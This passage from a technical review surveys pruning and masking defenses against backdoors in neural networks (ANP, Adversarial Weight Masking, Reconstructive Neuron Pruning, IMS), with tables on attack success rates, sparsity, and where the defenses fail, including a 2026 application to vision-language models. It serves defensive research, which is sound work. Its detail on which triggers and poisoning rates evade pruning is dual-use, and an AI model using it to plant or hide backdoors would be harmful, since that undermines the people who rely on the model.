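3. Give each filter in the original network a second value, between 1 and 2, and raise it as far as clean performance allows. Filters that are important to the clean task get high values.
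4. Add the two values for each filter and delete the 30 filters with the lowest totals from the original network.

Only the last step is a ranking, but it applies a hard mask to the original network, so the result can qualify as a backdoor-free subnetwork. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the average ASR over ten attacks fell from 99.4% to 4.03%, and clean accuracy dropped by about 0.7 points.

The assumption is weakest in networks trained with little weight decay or stopped before training had settled, because size is then a poorer guide to usefulness. In two of the more elaborate attacks, DFST and LIRA, backdoor filters can also be small and hard to tell from filters that do nothing, which is why the method needs its first step. The method also works less well when few images are poisoned. In a BadNets attack, it reduced the ASR to 0.47% with 5,000 poisoned images but only to 10.40% with 250,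 and in the latter case clean accuracy dropped by 6.6 points. When the attack moved every class to the next one, the ASR with 250 poisoned images was still 44.38% after the defense.

### How the rankings fared in later tests

The 2024 survey by Dunnett and colleagues tested activity, sensitivity and pre-activation rankings in 288 settings. All three had low median attack success rates, but they sometimes left much of the backdoor in place. None of the later pruning methods improved on the median results of *Fine-Pruning*. The comparison isn't quite fair, because *Fine-Pruning* includes fine-tuning and the two newer rankings only delete neurons, but it casts doubt on the large improvements that the newer papers reported.

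The sensitivity ranking had the most erratic effect on clean accuracy, and its typical accuracy loss rose markedly on the EfficientNet architecture. The cut-off may explain some of this. The survey used u = 3 for every dataset, whereas Zheng and colleagues had used u = 5 for Tiny ImageNet, and a lower value deletes more channels. A real defender would have no better information for choosing the cut-off. Dunnett and colleagues conclude that none of the properties these methods rely on is common to all backdoors, and that each probably holds only in settings similar to those where it was found.

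Two smaller comparisons help to separate bad rankings from inseparable backdoors. Zheng and colleagues in 2022 and Li and colleagues in 2024 both tested *Fine-Pruning* and the sensitivity ranking on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, with 10% of the data poisoned. In both tests, *Fine-Pruning* had 1% of the clean training data to work with. The table shows the ASR that remained for the six attacks they had in common. (The Trojan attack uses a trigger designed to excite particular neurons.)

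| Attack | *Fine-Pruning*, 2022 test (%) | *Fine-Pruning*, 2024 test (%) | Sensitivity, 2022 test (%) | Sensitivity, 2024 test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2.97 | 25.31 | 1.38 | 1.34 |
| Trojan | 86.43 | 62.57 | 2.06 | 2.87 |
| Blend | 3.24 | 76.44 | 1.90 | 1.67 |
| Clean-label | 93.21 | 36.42 | 2.84 | 1.54 |
| Input-aware | 21.33 | 38.95 | 9.88 | 4.71 |
| WaNet | 1.03 | 69.74 | 0.56 | 6.43 |

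The sensitivity results held up when a rival group tested them. The two groups that tested *Fine-Pruning* got very different results, presumably largely because they trained the networks or set up the method differently. Both were promoting a competing method and had little reason to get the best out of *Fine-Pruning*.

In the 2024 test, both methods started from the same backdoored networks. On the network with the Blend backdoor, *Fine-Pruning* left an ASR of 76.44%, while the sensitivity ranking reduced it to 1.67% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points. The network therefore contained a backdoor-free subnetwork that deleting the least active neurons had not produced.

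Against three attacks that were not in the 2022 test (FC, DFST and LIRA), the sensitivity ranking left an average ASR of 62% and lowered clean accuracy by nearly 11 points, so it was deleting channels that the clean task needed while missing much of the backdoor. On the same three networks, the size-based method of Li and colleagues left ASRs of 1.87%, 20.40% and 9.72% and lowered clean accuracy by at most 2.4 points. At least for FC, a good mask existed that the sensitivity ranking did not find.

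## Learning the mask by optimization

Ranking neurons requires guessing in advance which property reveals the backdoor. Later methods treat each mask entry as an adjustable number and let an optimizer find good values. Accuracy on clean images can't be the only goal, because the backdoored network already achieves that with nothing removed. When Wu and Wang optimized a mask for clean accuracy alone on a network with a BadNets backdoor, the ASR stayed high throughout the search and no mask entry came close to zero. Deleting the neurons with the lowest entries removed the backdoor once more than 5% of the neurons were gone, but clean accuracy then began to drop sharply, so the mask had not separated the backdoor's neurons from those the clean task needed.

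The search therefore needs a way to expose the backdoor without the trigger. Researchers have tried disturbing the neurons, disturbing the images, making the network forget its ordinary task, and testing what the deleted channels can do without the clean ones.

### Adversarial Neuron Pruning

Wu and Wang's own method, Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), disturbs the neurons. Suppose a neuron has incoming weights w and bias b, and z holds the outputs of the layer below. ANP multiplies the weights by one number and the bias by another, so the neuron computes

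h = ReLU((1 + δ) · (w · z) + (1 + ξ) · b),

where δ and ξ lie between −ε and ε. (Here ε limits the size of the disturbance. It is not the accuracy tolerance in the definition of a backdoor-free subnetwork.) An optimizer then chooses δ and ξ for every neuron at once to cause as many errors as possible on clean images.

Wu and Wang did this to three ResNet-18 networks: one clean, one with a BadNets backdoor and one with an input-aware backdoor. For the same ε, the backdoored networks made more errors than the clean one. They also assigned most of the misclassified images to the attacker's target label, although none of the images carried a trigger. The clean network's errors did not favour that label.

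Class imbalance does not seem to explain the difference in robustness, because a clean network trained on equally unbalanced data was about as robust as the ordinary clean one. The BadNets attack had relabelled images, leaving 7,250 training examples in the target class and 4,750 in every other class, which might have biased the network towards the target class.

The researchers think this happens because the disturbance activates dormant neurons. Suppose a backdoor neuron's weighted inputs add up to 0.5 on a clean image and its bias is −0.6. The total is −0.1, so the neuron outputs zero. With ε = 0.4, the optimizer can raise the weighted inputs to 1.4 × 0.5 = 0.7 and shrink the bias to 0.6 × −0.6 = −0.36. The neuron then outputs 0.34, as it might if the image contained a faint trigger.

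This only works if the neuron receives some input from clean images. In Network 1 from the section on definitions, the trigger neuron h2 = ReLU(t) has no bias and receives exactly zero from every clean image. Multiplying that zero by 1.4 still gives zero, so ANP would never find h2. Inputs of exactly zero are presumably rare in a large trained network, but ANP would also miss a neuron that needs a very large disturbance to activate.

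To turn this sensitivity into a mask, ANP solves

min over m of α · L(m ⊙ w, b) + (1 − α) · max over δ, ξ of L((m + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b),

where L is the network's average loss, a measure of its error, on clean images. The first term rewards masks that preserve clean accuracy. The second rewards masks that leave the network accurate even under the worst disturbance, and α sets the balance between the two. In the example above, a mask entry of zero leaves the neuron with at most 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 from its inputs, which can't overcome the bias of −0.36, so the neuron stays silent.

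The search has five steps:

1. Set every mask entry to 1.
2. Take a batch of clean images, start from a random disturbance, and move δ and ξ one step in the direction that increases the loss, staying within ε.
3. Adjust the mask to reduce the combined loss, keeping each entry between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, 2,000 times in all.
5. Set entries below 0.2 to zero and the rest to one, and apply this hard mask to the original network.

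Batch normalisation would cancel a change to the weights and bias, so in networks that use it, ANP instead perturbs and masks the trained scale and shift applied after normalisation.

Wu and Wang used α = 0.2, ε = 0.4 and 500 clean CIFAR-10 images for the results tabulated in the section on definitions. ANP brought the ASR below 1% for five of the six attacks and reduced accuracy by an average of 1.47 points. In their tests on the same networks, *Fine-Pruning* left an average ASR of about 21%. With only 50 clean images, ANP still brought the average ASR down to about 2%, but the accuracy loss grew to about 6.5 points.

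A more thorough search for the worst disturbance can make the result better or worse. With ε = 0.1, one step per round left the Blend attack with an ASR of 65.19%, and ten steps left 0.90%. With ε = 0.4, one step left 0.46% and ten steps left 31.34%. Wu and Wang suggest that a strong disturbance makes so many neurons sensitive that the backdoor neurons no longer stand out. A defender would have trouble spotting the failure, since clean accuracy was 94.28% in the bad case and 93.44% in the good one. Wu and Wang propose tuning the settings on a known attack such as BadNets and then using them against unknown attacks, which worked in their tests on Blend.

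### Adversarial Weight Masking

With ten clean images, the disturbed neurons no longer favoured the target label when Chai and Chen repeated the experiment, so ANP had little to go on. Their method, Adversarial Weight Masking, disturbs the images instead. It solves

min over m of α · L(x; m ⊙ θ) + β · max over Δ of L(x + Δ; m ⊙ θ) + γ · ‖m‖₁,

where α, β and γ set the importance of each term. Δ is a single pattern added to every clean image, and the optimizer chooses it to cause as many errors as possible. The hope is that the most damaging pattern will be the attacker's trigger or something with a similar effect. The mask m is soft and covers individual weights, and the last term, the sum of its entries, favours lower ones.

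The total change that Δ makes to the pixels has an upper limit, which by default is large enough to alter about a quarter of a CIFAR-10 image significantly. One of the real triggers was about a ninth of that size. Removing the limit weakened the defense. With 200 clean images and a watermark trigger, it raised the ASR from 11.10% to 32.16%.

Chai and Chen added the changes one at a time to see what each contributed. The table shows their results for a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor, using ten clean images. The network's clean accuracy was 87.83% before any repair.

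| Version | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ANP | 53.26 | 34.38 |
| Soft weight masks instead of neuron masks | 73.34 | 10.16 |
| Images disturbed instead of the network | 80.38 | 10.41 |
| Penalty on the mask added (full method) | 76.46 | 8.98 |

Changing the mask produced most of the improvement in this case. Searching for a trigger raised clean accuracy by a further seven points but did not reduce the ASR. The full method also failed in some of the researchers' own tests. With 50 clean images, it left an ASR of 45.36% on a small network attacked with a nearly invisible trigger.

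### Reconstructive Neuron Pruning

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, found a way to bring out the backdoor without looking for a worst-case disturbance. (This is a different group from the one that ranked filters by size.) Their method first damages the network's ordinary skills:

1. Unlearn. Train all the weights to increase the loss on a few clean images, and stop when accuracy falls to the level of random guessing. This gives a damaged network with parameters θ̂.
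2. Recover. Freeze θ̂, give each filter a mask entry between 0 and 1, and adjust the entries to reduce the loss on the same images.
3. Prune. Delete the filters with low mask entries from the original, undamaged network.

Training on clean images mainly damages the weights that clean images use, so the backdoor survives the first step. The damaged network tends to give every clean image the attacker's target label. Li and colleagues argue that recovery then forces the network to repurpose the backdoor's filters, which shows up as low mask entries. A simpler explanation may be that the mask can only turn filters down, and when a network keeps labelling images "aeroplane", turning down the filters that push it towards that label reduces the loss.

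Both training steps are necessary. On a BadNets network, recovery without unlearning left the ASR at 100%. Wu and Wang got a similar result when they trained a mask only for clean accuracy. Unlearning without recovery reduced the ASR to zero but also lowered clean accuracy to 40.5%. With both steps, the ASR was 0.20% and clean accuracy was 92.22%, down from 93.40%.

Li and colleagues compared their method with ANP on 12 attacks, using ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 and 500 clean images. Their method reduced the average ASR from 96.34% to 5.03% and lost 1.4 points of clean accuracy, while ANP reduced the ASR to 14.25% and lost 2.9 points. The gap was largest on FC, an attack that makes the network's internal response to triggered images resemble its response to clean images of the target class. ANP left an ASR of 74.75% and reduced clean accuracy to 81.97%, while the new method left an ASR of 1.80% and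 kept accuracy at 90.93%, less than four points below the original. Because the new method applies a hard mask to unchanged weights, this result shows that the network contained a backdoor-free subnetwork that ANP missed.

### Testing a mask by its inverse

The methods described so far check only the network that remains after the deletions. Invertible Masking using Selection (IMS), which Dunnett and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, also checks the opposite network, which keeps the deleted channels and loses the ones needed for the clean task. If the mask has deleted the right channels, this opposite network should still respond to the trigger but fail on clean images.

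Because IMS lets most channels serve both tasks, it applies the mask and its inverse only to a selected minority. Each channel has two adjustable numbers between 0 and 1. The first, a, indicates whether the channel belongs to the clean task or the backdoor. The second, s, indicates whether the two tasks share it. The channel's entries in the mask, a′, and in the inverse mask, ā′, are

a′ = σ(k(a − 0.5)) + s · σ(k(0.5 − a))

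ā′ = σ(k(0.5 − a)) + s · σ(k(a − 0.5)),

where σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and k makes it steep. Dunnett and colleagues set k to 20, so an a of 0.7 already gives σ(k(a − 0.5)) = 0.98. The two entries always add up to 1 + s, which leads to three basic kinds of channel:

| a | s | Mask entry a′ | Inverse entry ā′ | Use of the channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | clean task only |
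| near 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | backdoor only |
| any value | 1 | 1 | 1 | shared, so neither mask removes it |

Values of s between 0 and 1 are possible too. A channel with a = 0 and s = 0.3 stays in the masked network at 30% of its strength.

The search works by comparing the outputs of three networks: the original, the masked one and the inverse-masked one. Each output is a list of probabilities, one for each class. For two such lists q and r, let ⟨q, r⟩ be the sum of the products of their matching entries, which is the chance that a label drawn from q matches a label drawn from r. The two losses are

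Agree(q, r) = −log⟨q, r⟩

Disagree(q, r) = −log(1 − ⟨q, r⟩).

For the lists (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2), the chance of a match is 0.74, so Agree is 0.30 and Disagree is 1.35. Minimising Agree makes the outputs more alike, and minimising Disagree makes them less alike.

Let p be the original network's output on a clean image, p_M the masked network's and p_I the inverse-masked network's. A hat marks the output on the same image after a disturbance Δ, so p̂_M is the masked network's output on the disturbed image. The search begins with clean images only and minimises

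Agree(p_M, p) + Disagree(p_I, p) + λ · (average of all s).

At this stage, the mask has to preserve the network's predictions on clean images and its inverse has to ruin them, so the inverse removes channels that matter to the clean task.

IMS then alternates between an inner and an outer problem. The inner problem finds a stand-in for the trigger, with a separate Δ for each image, by minimising

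Disagree(p̂, p) + Agree(p̂, p̂_I).

The disturbance must change the original network's answer, and the inverse-masked network must give the same new answer. Since the inverse-masked network lacks channels the clean task needs, a disturbance that works on both networks probably acts through the backdoor. An ordinary adversarial disturbance might exploit weaknesses in how the network performs the clean task, and a mask trained against it could remove the wrong channels.

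The outer problem holds these disturbances fixed and adjusts a and s to minimise

Agree(p_M, p) + Agree(p̂_M, p) + Disagree(p̂_I, p) + Agree(p̂, p̂_I) + Disagree(p_I, p) + λ · (average of all s).

The first two terms require the masked network to give the original answer whether or not the image contains the disturbance. The next two require the inverse-masked network to keep responding to the disturbance as the original network does. The fifth requires the inverse-masked network to fail on clean images.

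Dunnett and colleagues say the λ term guards against deleting too much, but their formula penalizes s, which would push channels out of the shared group and lead to more deletions. Their test results are consistent with the description, not the formula. Raising λ from 10 to 100 on a BadNets network reduced the accuracy loss from 4.2% to 2.8% and raised the attack success rate from zero to 13.5%, as expected if fewer channels were deleted. The penalty presumably applies to 1 − s.

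The evidence that the inverse mask retains the backdoor is indirect. If the disturbances act through the backdoor, they should often produce the attacker's target label, even though the search does not use that label. In most of the tests, they produced it more often than chance. The ASR after masking was lower in the tests where they produced it more often.

The preparatory stage matters most for the harder attacks. On a traffic-sign network with an input-aware backdoor, IMS left an ASR of 1.1% with that stage and 56.1% without it. With BadNets, the stage made almost no difference. For the input-aware attack, raising λ from 10 to 15 also increased the ASR from 1.1% to 52.1%.

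### The 2025 comparison

The 288 cases in the 2025 tests by Dunnett and colleagues cover every combination of eight attacks, four architectures, three datasets and three shares of poisoned data (1%, 5% and 10%). The table gives medians for the four learned masks, for *Fine-Pruning*, and for FT-SAM, one of the best recent repair methods, which fine-tunes without deleting anything. The accuracy loss is a percentage of the original clean accuracy.

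| Method | ASR, 2 images per class (%) | Accuracy loss, 2 images (%) | ASR, 100 images per class (%) | Accuracy loss, 100 images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANP | 51.4 | 0.0 | 16.7 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial Weight Masking | 79.0 | 0.0 | 66.5 | 0.4 |
| Reconstructive Neuron Pruning | 71.1 | 0.0 | 80.6 | 0.0 |
| IMS | 5.6 | 17.3 | 4.2 | 6.5 |
| *Fine-Pruning* | 29.5 | 3.2 | 12.4 | 0.4 |
| FT-SAM | 4.6 | 19.0 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

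IMS left a far lower ASR than the other three learned masks and restored the correct label on more triggered images. But it also lowered clean accuracy by 6.5%, even with 100 images per class, while the others typically lowered it by almost nothing. Some of the difference in ASR may therefore come from how much each method deletes. Comparing their ASRs at the same loss of accuracy would be a fairer test of how well they identify the backdoor.

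With 100 clean images per class, fine-tuning was the better choice. FT-SAM had a lower median ASR than IMS and a median accuracy loss of zero. With two images per class, both methods seriously reduced accuracy, though IMS reduced it slightly less.

A further test used a subset of ImageNet, whose photographs are larger than those in the main datasets. Dunnett and colleagues say that IMS performed about as well there as elsewhere, and it did for two of the three attacks. For BadNets, the oldest and simplest attack, the median ASR was still 63.0% with 100 clean images per class, compared with 2.4% on CIFAR-10. (IMS also struggled with the input-aware attack on vision transformers, a newer kind of image network.)

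### Why the early results shrank

In Wu and Wang's tests, adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) left an average attack success rate of about 1%. In tests four years later, its median rate was 16.7% at best. A shortage of clean images can't be the whole explanation, because 100 images per class is 1,000 images on CIFAR-10, twice the 500 that Wu and Wang used.

Later tests covered harder conditions. Wu and Wang's main results came from one architecture and one dataset, and the poisoning rates they report are roughly 5% to 8%. When Li and colleagues poisoned only 500 CIFAR-10 images, or 1% of the training set, ANP left a BadNets ASR of 75.8% and reduced clean accuracy to 59.42%, while their own method left an ASR of 5.29% and a clean accuracy of 84.8%. With 250 poisoned images, their method removed the backdoor only by reducing accuracy to 56.32%. They suggest that when a backdoor is learned from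 few examples, its neurons are harder to tell apart from those used for the clean task. EfficientNet, a compact architecture, was also difficult: on a BadNets network of this type, ANP reduced clean accuracy from 76.74% to 34.31%, and Li and colleagues' method reduced it to 65.62%. A third of the cases in the 2025 comparison have 1% poisoned data, and a quarter use a version of EfficientNet.

ANP did worse when another group tested it, even under similar conditions. Wu and Wang reported a clean accuracy of 90.20% after removing a BadNets backdoor from a ResNet-18 trained with about 5% poisoned data. Li and colleagues ran almost the same experiment with Wu and Wang's code and recommended settings, and accuracy fell to 78.83%.

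The choice of cut-off may matter still more. Li and colleagues applied several to a single learned mask for a BadNets network, deleting every filter whose entry was below the cut-off:

| Cut-off | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 93.39 | 100 |
| 0.6 | 92.84 | 95.50 |
| 0.65 | 92.8 | 81 |
| 0.7 | 92.22 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 91.17 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 86.92 | 0 |

Between 0.65 and 0.7, the ASR drops from 81% to almost zero, while accuracy changes by about half a point. A defender can measure only the accuracy, so they cannot tell that 0.65 is too low. Li and colleagues recommend accepting a drop of about 2% in accuracy, which would have been enough here. In the 2025 comparison, their method had a median accuracy loss of zero and a median ASR of about 80%, apparently because it stopped too early. If so, the method may have failed even though it ordered the filters well.

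Adversarial Weight Masking's low score may have a different cause, since Chai and Chen's lenient limit on the ASR can't account for a median of 66.5%. Dunnett and colleagues describe the method as masking whole channels, but Chai and Chen designed it to mask individual weights. If the tested version did mask channels, it lacked the change that helped most in Chai and Chen's own trials.

Rivalry may also have played a part, as it may have in the tests of *Fine-Pruning*. But the 2024 survey by Dunnett and colleagues, which did not introduce a new method, also reached an unfavorable conclusion. After 122,236 experiments with 16 methods, they concluded that most of the newer ones offered no substantial improvement over two of the earliest. They also pointed out that researchers often test a new defense on a narrow range of attacks, datasets and architectures. The designers of IMS tested it on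 a much wider range, but its results may also be weaker when others test it.

Later work has mostly used learned or estimated masks as a point of comparison. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) estimates how the trigger changes a network's internal activity and uses the estimate to guide fine-tuning. When the researchers used the same estimate to choose neurons to prune instead, the ASR was still 69.89% for the Trojan attack on CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning the pruned networks preserved accuracy but revived some of the backdoors. The ASR for BadNets on CIFAR-10 returned to 100%, evidently because pruning had left enough of that backdoor in place for further training to restore it.

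*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) applies ANP to models that answer questions about images or describe them. The researchers masked only the adapter, a small component of the model, and used ε = 0.012 and a cut-off of 0.5, compared with Wu and Wang's 0.4 and 0.2. For one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, the search required so much computing power that they used 128 clean examples instead of 500.

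## How much of the network has to be removed

The share of neurons that had to be removed ranges from under 1% to more than 80% across published studies. In *Fine-Pruning*, the attack success rate dropped only after pruning had removed 68% to 82% of the neurons, depending on the network. Wu and Wang, who learned their masks by perturbing neurons, had to remove only about 5%. Much of the gap arises because researchers counted different sets of neurons and because some of the neurons they removed had nothing to do with the backdoor.

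### Deleting neurons that do nothing

The *Fine-Pruning* figure is a percentage of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, while Wu and Wang's is a percentage of all neurons in the network. The speech-recognition network in *Fine-Pruning* has 256 neurons in its last convolutional layer and 1,770 altogether. Removing 68% to 82% of the layer therefore removes 174 to 210 neurons, which is only 10% to 12% of the network.

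That is still too high as an estimate of the backdoor's size. The method starts with the least active neurons, and many of those respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs. If a neuron outputs zero on every test input of both kinds, someone could put it back after the pruning without changing a single answer. (Since the method prunes only one layer, the restored neuron would still receive the same inputs as before.)

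Suppose a layer has 100 neurons, of which 70 do nothing, 5 detect the trigger and 25 serve the clean task. If the trigger neurons are slightly active on clean images, they come just after the idle ones in the ranking. The ASR then falls only when 70 to 75 neurons are gone, and the reported sparsity is about 75%. But deleting only the five trigger neurons would have the same effect, and if the backdoor needs all five, deleting one would be enough.

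In general, let D be the set of neurons that a successful mask deletes, U the ones in D that never respond to any test input, and d the smallest number of deletions that would have worked. Then

d ≤ |D| − |U| ≤ |D|,

where the bars count the neurons in a set. A reported sparsity is therefore an upper bound on the smallest sufficient removal. A lower bound is much harder to get, because it requires showing that no smaller set works. In ResNet-18, testing all 4,810 single neurons is easy, but there are 11.6 million pairs and 18.5 billion triples.

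*Fine-Pruning* does not count the idle neurons in its ordinary backdoored networks, but its pruning-aware attack suggests how many neurons a layer can spare. In that attack, the attacker first prunes the network, then trains what remains on poisoned data and puts the deleted neurons back as decoys. In the speech and traffic-sign networks built this way, clean and triggered inputs together activated only 3% to 15% of the last convolutional layer. In the face network, about 84% of the layer stayed dormant for both. An ordinary attack doesn't confine both tasks to a pruned network, so its network may use more of the layer. Still, most of the neurons deleted in *Fine-Pruning* were probably ones the network could do without.

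### Counting neurons in the Blend experiment

Wu and Wang also counted the neurons that each search removed in the Blend tests where they varied the size of the disturbance, ε, and the number of steps. Before pruning, the network had a clean accuracy of 94.82% and an attack success rate of 100%.

| ε | Steps | Neurons removed | Share of all 4,810 (%) | ASR left (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
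| 0.1 | 1 | 159 | 3.3 | 65.19 | 93.62 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 188 | 3.9 | 13.40 | 93.07 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 235 | 4.9 | 1.06 | 92.95 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 259 | 5.4 | 0.90 | 92.72 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 233 | 4.8 | 0.46 | 93.44 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 239 | 5.0 | 1.30 | 94.07 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 281 | 5.8 | 5.30 | 93.57 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 296 | 6.2 | 31.34 | 94.28 |

With ε = 0.1, the backdoor appears to occupy about 235 neurons. Increasing the number of deleted neurons from 159 to 188 lowers the ASR by 52 points, increasing it to 235 lowers the ASR by another 12, and the last 24 deletions barely change it.

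The results for ε = 0.4 contradict this. Removing 233 neurons reduces the ASR to 0.46%, but removing 296 leaves it at 31.34%. Even the mask from the first group with 188 deletions leaves a lower ASR. Each row comes from a separate search, so a larger mask need not include the neurons in a smaller one. The search that deleted 296 neurons evidently missed some that mattered to the backdoor. It also lowered clean accuracy by only half a point, so many of its deletions probably had little effect on either task.

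The number of neurons that must be removed also depends on the thresholds. Reducing the ASR to 15% or less takes 188 deletions, and reducing it to 5% or less takes 233. Deleting those 233 neurons lowers clean accuracy by 1.38 points, so if the drop may be at most one point, the smallest acceptable mask in the table has 239 deletions.

Some of those deletions are probably unnecessary. On a network with a BadNets backdoor, Wu and Wang found that about 1% more of the neurons, or roughly 48, had to be removed after a search of 2,000 rounds than after a shorter one. They suspect that a long search also gives low mask values to neurons that are sensitive but unrelated to the backdoor. After a search of only 20 rounds, deleting the lowest-ranked 4% of neurons reduced the ASR to 6.28%, but clean accuracy was only 86.65%, and the ASR rose again once more than 10% of the neurons had been deleted. The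 ASR can rise this way if the deletions damage the clean task and push ordinary images towards the target label.

### Smaller masks

If 5% is only an upper bound, a better choice of neurons should remove the backdoor with fewer deletions. Two other methods appear to do this. *Few-shot Backdoor Defense Using Shapley Estimation* (2021) reports removing backdoors by pruning about 1% of all neurons, usually with less than a 1% loss of accuracy. In a network the size of Wu and Wang's ResNet-18, that would be about 48 neurons.

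The method ranks neurons by their Shapley value, a measure from game theory. Here, a neuron's Shapley value is the average change in the attack success rate (ASR) when that neuron is added to different combinations of the others. The researchers measure the ASR with a reconstructed trigger. A neuron that has no effect in any combination scores zero, so the method does not prioritize it for deletion. The disadvantage is that reconstructing the trigger can take a long time.

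Pruning by the size-based ranking that Li, Jiang and Yi published in 2024 removes even fewer neurons. It deletes 30 filters from a ResNet-18, or about 0.6% of the neurons by Wu and Wang's count. Each of the three groups trained its own networks, so 30 or 48 deletions might not have been enough for Wu and Wang's. Still, the smaller figures are evidence against treating 5% as the size of a typical backdoor.

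### Layers

The number of deletions also depends on the layer. The table gives the full results for two classifiers that Wu and Wang trained on the same digits, a small convolutional network and a fully connected network.

| Network | Where they deleted neurons | Neurons removed | Share of eligible neurons (%) | ASR left (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | nowhere | 0 | 0 | 99.99 | 99.34 |
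| Convolutional | any layer | 8 of 560 | 1.4 | 0.32 | 99.22 |
| Convolutional | convolutional layers | 2 of 48 | 4.2 | 0.43 | 99.04 |
| Convolutional | fully connected layer | 150 of 512 | 29.3 | 4.42 | 92.48 |
| Fully connected | nowhere | 0 | 0 | 100.00 | 98.08 |
| Fully connected | any layer | 560 of 2,000 | 28.0 | 1.93 | 93.86 |

The search deleted eight of 560 neurons (1.4%) when it could use any layer of the convolutional network. When limited to the convolutional layers, it deleted two of 48 (4.2%), both in the second layer, with almost the same result. Those two neurons were also available to the first search, so it deleted at least four times as many as necessary. The percentages are misleading because they are based on different totals.

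Deleting 150 neurons from the fully connected layer did worse on both measures. Wu and Wang suggest that the neurons most closely tied to a simple trigger tend to be in the early layers. That would fit the network's design. One convolutional filter can respond to little besides the trigger's pattern, but by the fully connected layer, the signal may have spread over many neurons that also serve the clean task. In the fully connected network, which has no filters, the search had to remove 28% of the neurons, and accuracy fell by more than four points.

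If this explanation is right, *Fine-Pruning* may have needed so many deletions partly because it pruned the last convolutional layer. But its networks and triggers were also different, so the digit results may not apply to it.

The number of weights a neuron mask removes also depends on which layers the neurons are in. In the version of ResNet-18 usually trained on CIFAR-10, most channels in the first group of layers have 576 incoming weights, while most of those in the last group have 4,608. Deleting 233 neurons could therefore remove about 1% of the network's weights or nearly 10%, depending on where they are. Chai and Chen's weight masks don't show how many weights a backdoor needs, because the masks are soft and can shrink weights without removing them. Chai and Chen list the contribution of different layers as an open question.

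### Architectures

A pruning percentage that works for one architecture may be too much for another. When Wu and Wang pruned four networks with BadNets backdoors, they had to remove 5% of ResNet-18's neurons to get a low attack success rate (ASR). Removing more than 5% from MobileNet-V2, a compact network designed for phones, greatly reduced its clean accuracy, presumably because a small network has fewer neurons to spare.

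MobileNet-V2 contained a backdoor-free subnetwork. Wu and Wang found it by deleting every neuron whose mask value fell below a cut-off, without fixing the number of deleted neurons in advance. Any cut-off between 0.2 and 0.5 gave high accuracy and a low attack success rate in all four networks. They had to halve ε for MobileNet-V2 because the search did not converge with the usual value.

Pruning may be able to remove more of a vision transformer. When Dunnett and colleagues applied their invertible masks to one, they dropped the term that guards against excessive pruning, because earlier work had found that such networks tolerate heavy pruning. Against the BadNets and BPP attacks, the median attack success rate was at most 6.9% and the median accuracy loss was at most 4%.

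### When the percentage measures something else

A limit on accuracy loss can stop pruning before it removes the backdoor. *TARE* (2026) ranked neurons with Wu and Wang's method and deleted as many as it could while losing no more than two percentage points of accuracy. The average attack success rate was still 51%, and the method removed the backdoor in only 3 of 14 cases. The accuracy limit determined how many neurons were deleted, so that number is a poor measure of how many the backdoor used.

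Heavy pruning can also lower the ASR by breaking the whole network. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) applied *Fine-Pruning* to object detectors, which find and label several objects in a picture, and deleted between 10% and 90% of the neurons eligible for pruning. The ASR fell below 50% only after more than 50% of these neurons were deleted in YOLOv5, 60% in DINO and 70% in FCOS, and by then the detectors had become much worse at ordinary detection. For attacks that make objects disappear, the ASR rose steadily with pruning, possibly because a damaged detector misses more objects anyway.

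*Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models* (2025) found a similar trade-off in a network that generates molecules. The researchers deleted the least active neurons and then fine-tuned the rest. Deleting 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the neurons left an ASR of 95%, 67%, 54% and 47%, respectively. Without the trigger, the share of generated molecules that were valid fell to 86% at 30% deletion and to 55% at 40%. None of these percentages is an upper bound on how much has to be removed, because that requires both a low ASR and a small loss on the clean task.

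### Pruning that keeps the backdoor

All the masks so far are meant to delete the backdoor and keep the clean task. In *Quarantine*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that ordinary pruning can delete the clean task and keep the backdoor. They used Frankle and Carbin's method for finding lottery tickets, but trained on the poisoned data. In each round, they deleted the smallest 20% of the remaining weights and reset the others to their values from early in training. They skipped the reset in the last round, so the final network kept its trained weights.

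After n rounds, the method has removed 1 − 0.8ⁿ of the weights, or 89% after 10 rounds and 99.1% after 21. Chen and colleagues give sparsity as the share of weights removed in their main results, but they also describe one subnetwork as having "0.05% sparsity", which must be the share kept.

Clean accuracy and the ASR both stayed close to those of the full network until the method had removed about 90% of the weights. Beyond 99%, clean accuracy fell much further than the ASR. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 with a small coloured patch as the trigger, the subnetwork that kept 0.05% of the weights had an ASR of 94.49% and a clean accuracy of 11.38%, where guessing would give 10%. Chen and colleagues call such a subnetwork a winning Trojan ticket. The usual ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10 has about 270,000 weights. If theirs was the same size, about 140 weights were enough to keep the backdoor working,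 not counting the normalisation settings, which this kind of pruning usually leaves unchanged.

Those two numbers alone don't prove that the ticket detects the trigger. A broken network that gave every image the target label would have a clean accuracy of 10% and an ASR of 100%. Network 1 from the section on definitions does this once h1 is removed.

The researchers' attempts to reconstruct the trigger provide better evidence. For each class, they searched for the smallest pattern that would make the ticket choose that class. A network that always chose the target label would need no pattern. When the search started from 100 ordinary photographs, the pattern for the target class had a size of 40.4. The real trigger, a 5-by-5-pixel square, has a size of 25 on the same scale. So the ticket seems to respond to something like the trigger.

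The ticket also gave better reconstructions than the full network. The table shows how often the recovered pattern worked as a trigger for three attacks on ResNet-20 when the search started from images of random noise.

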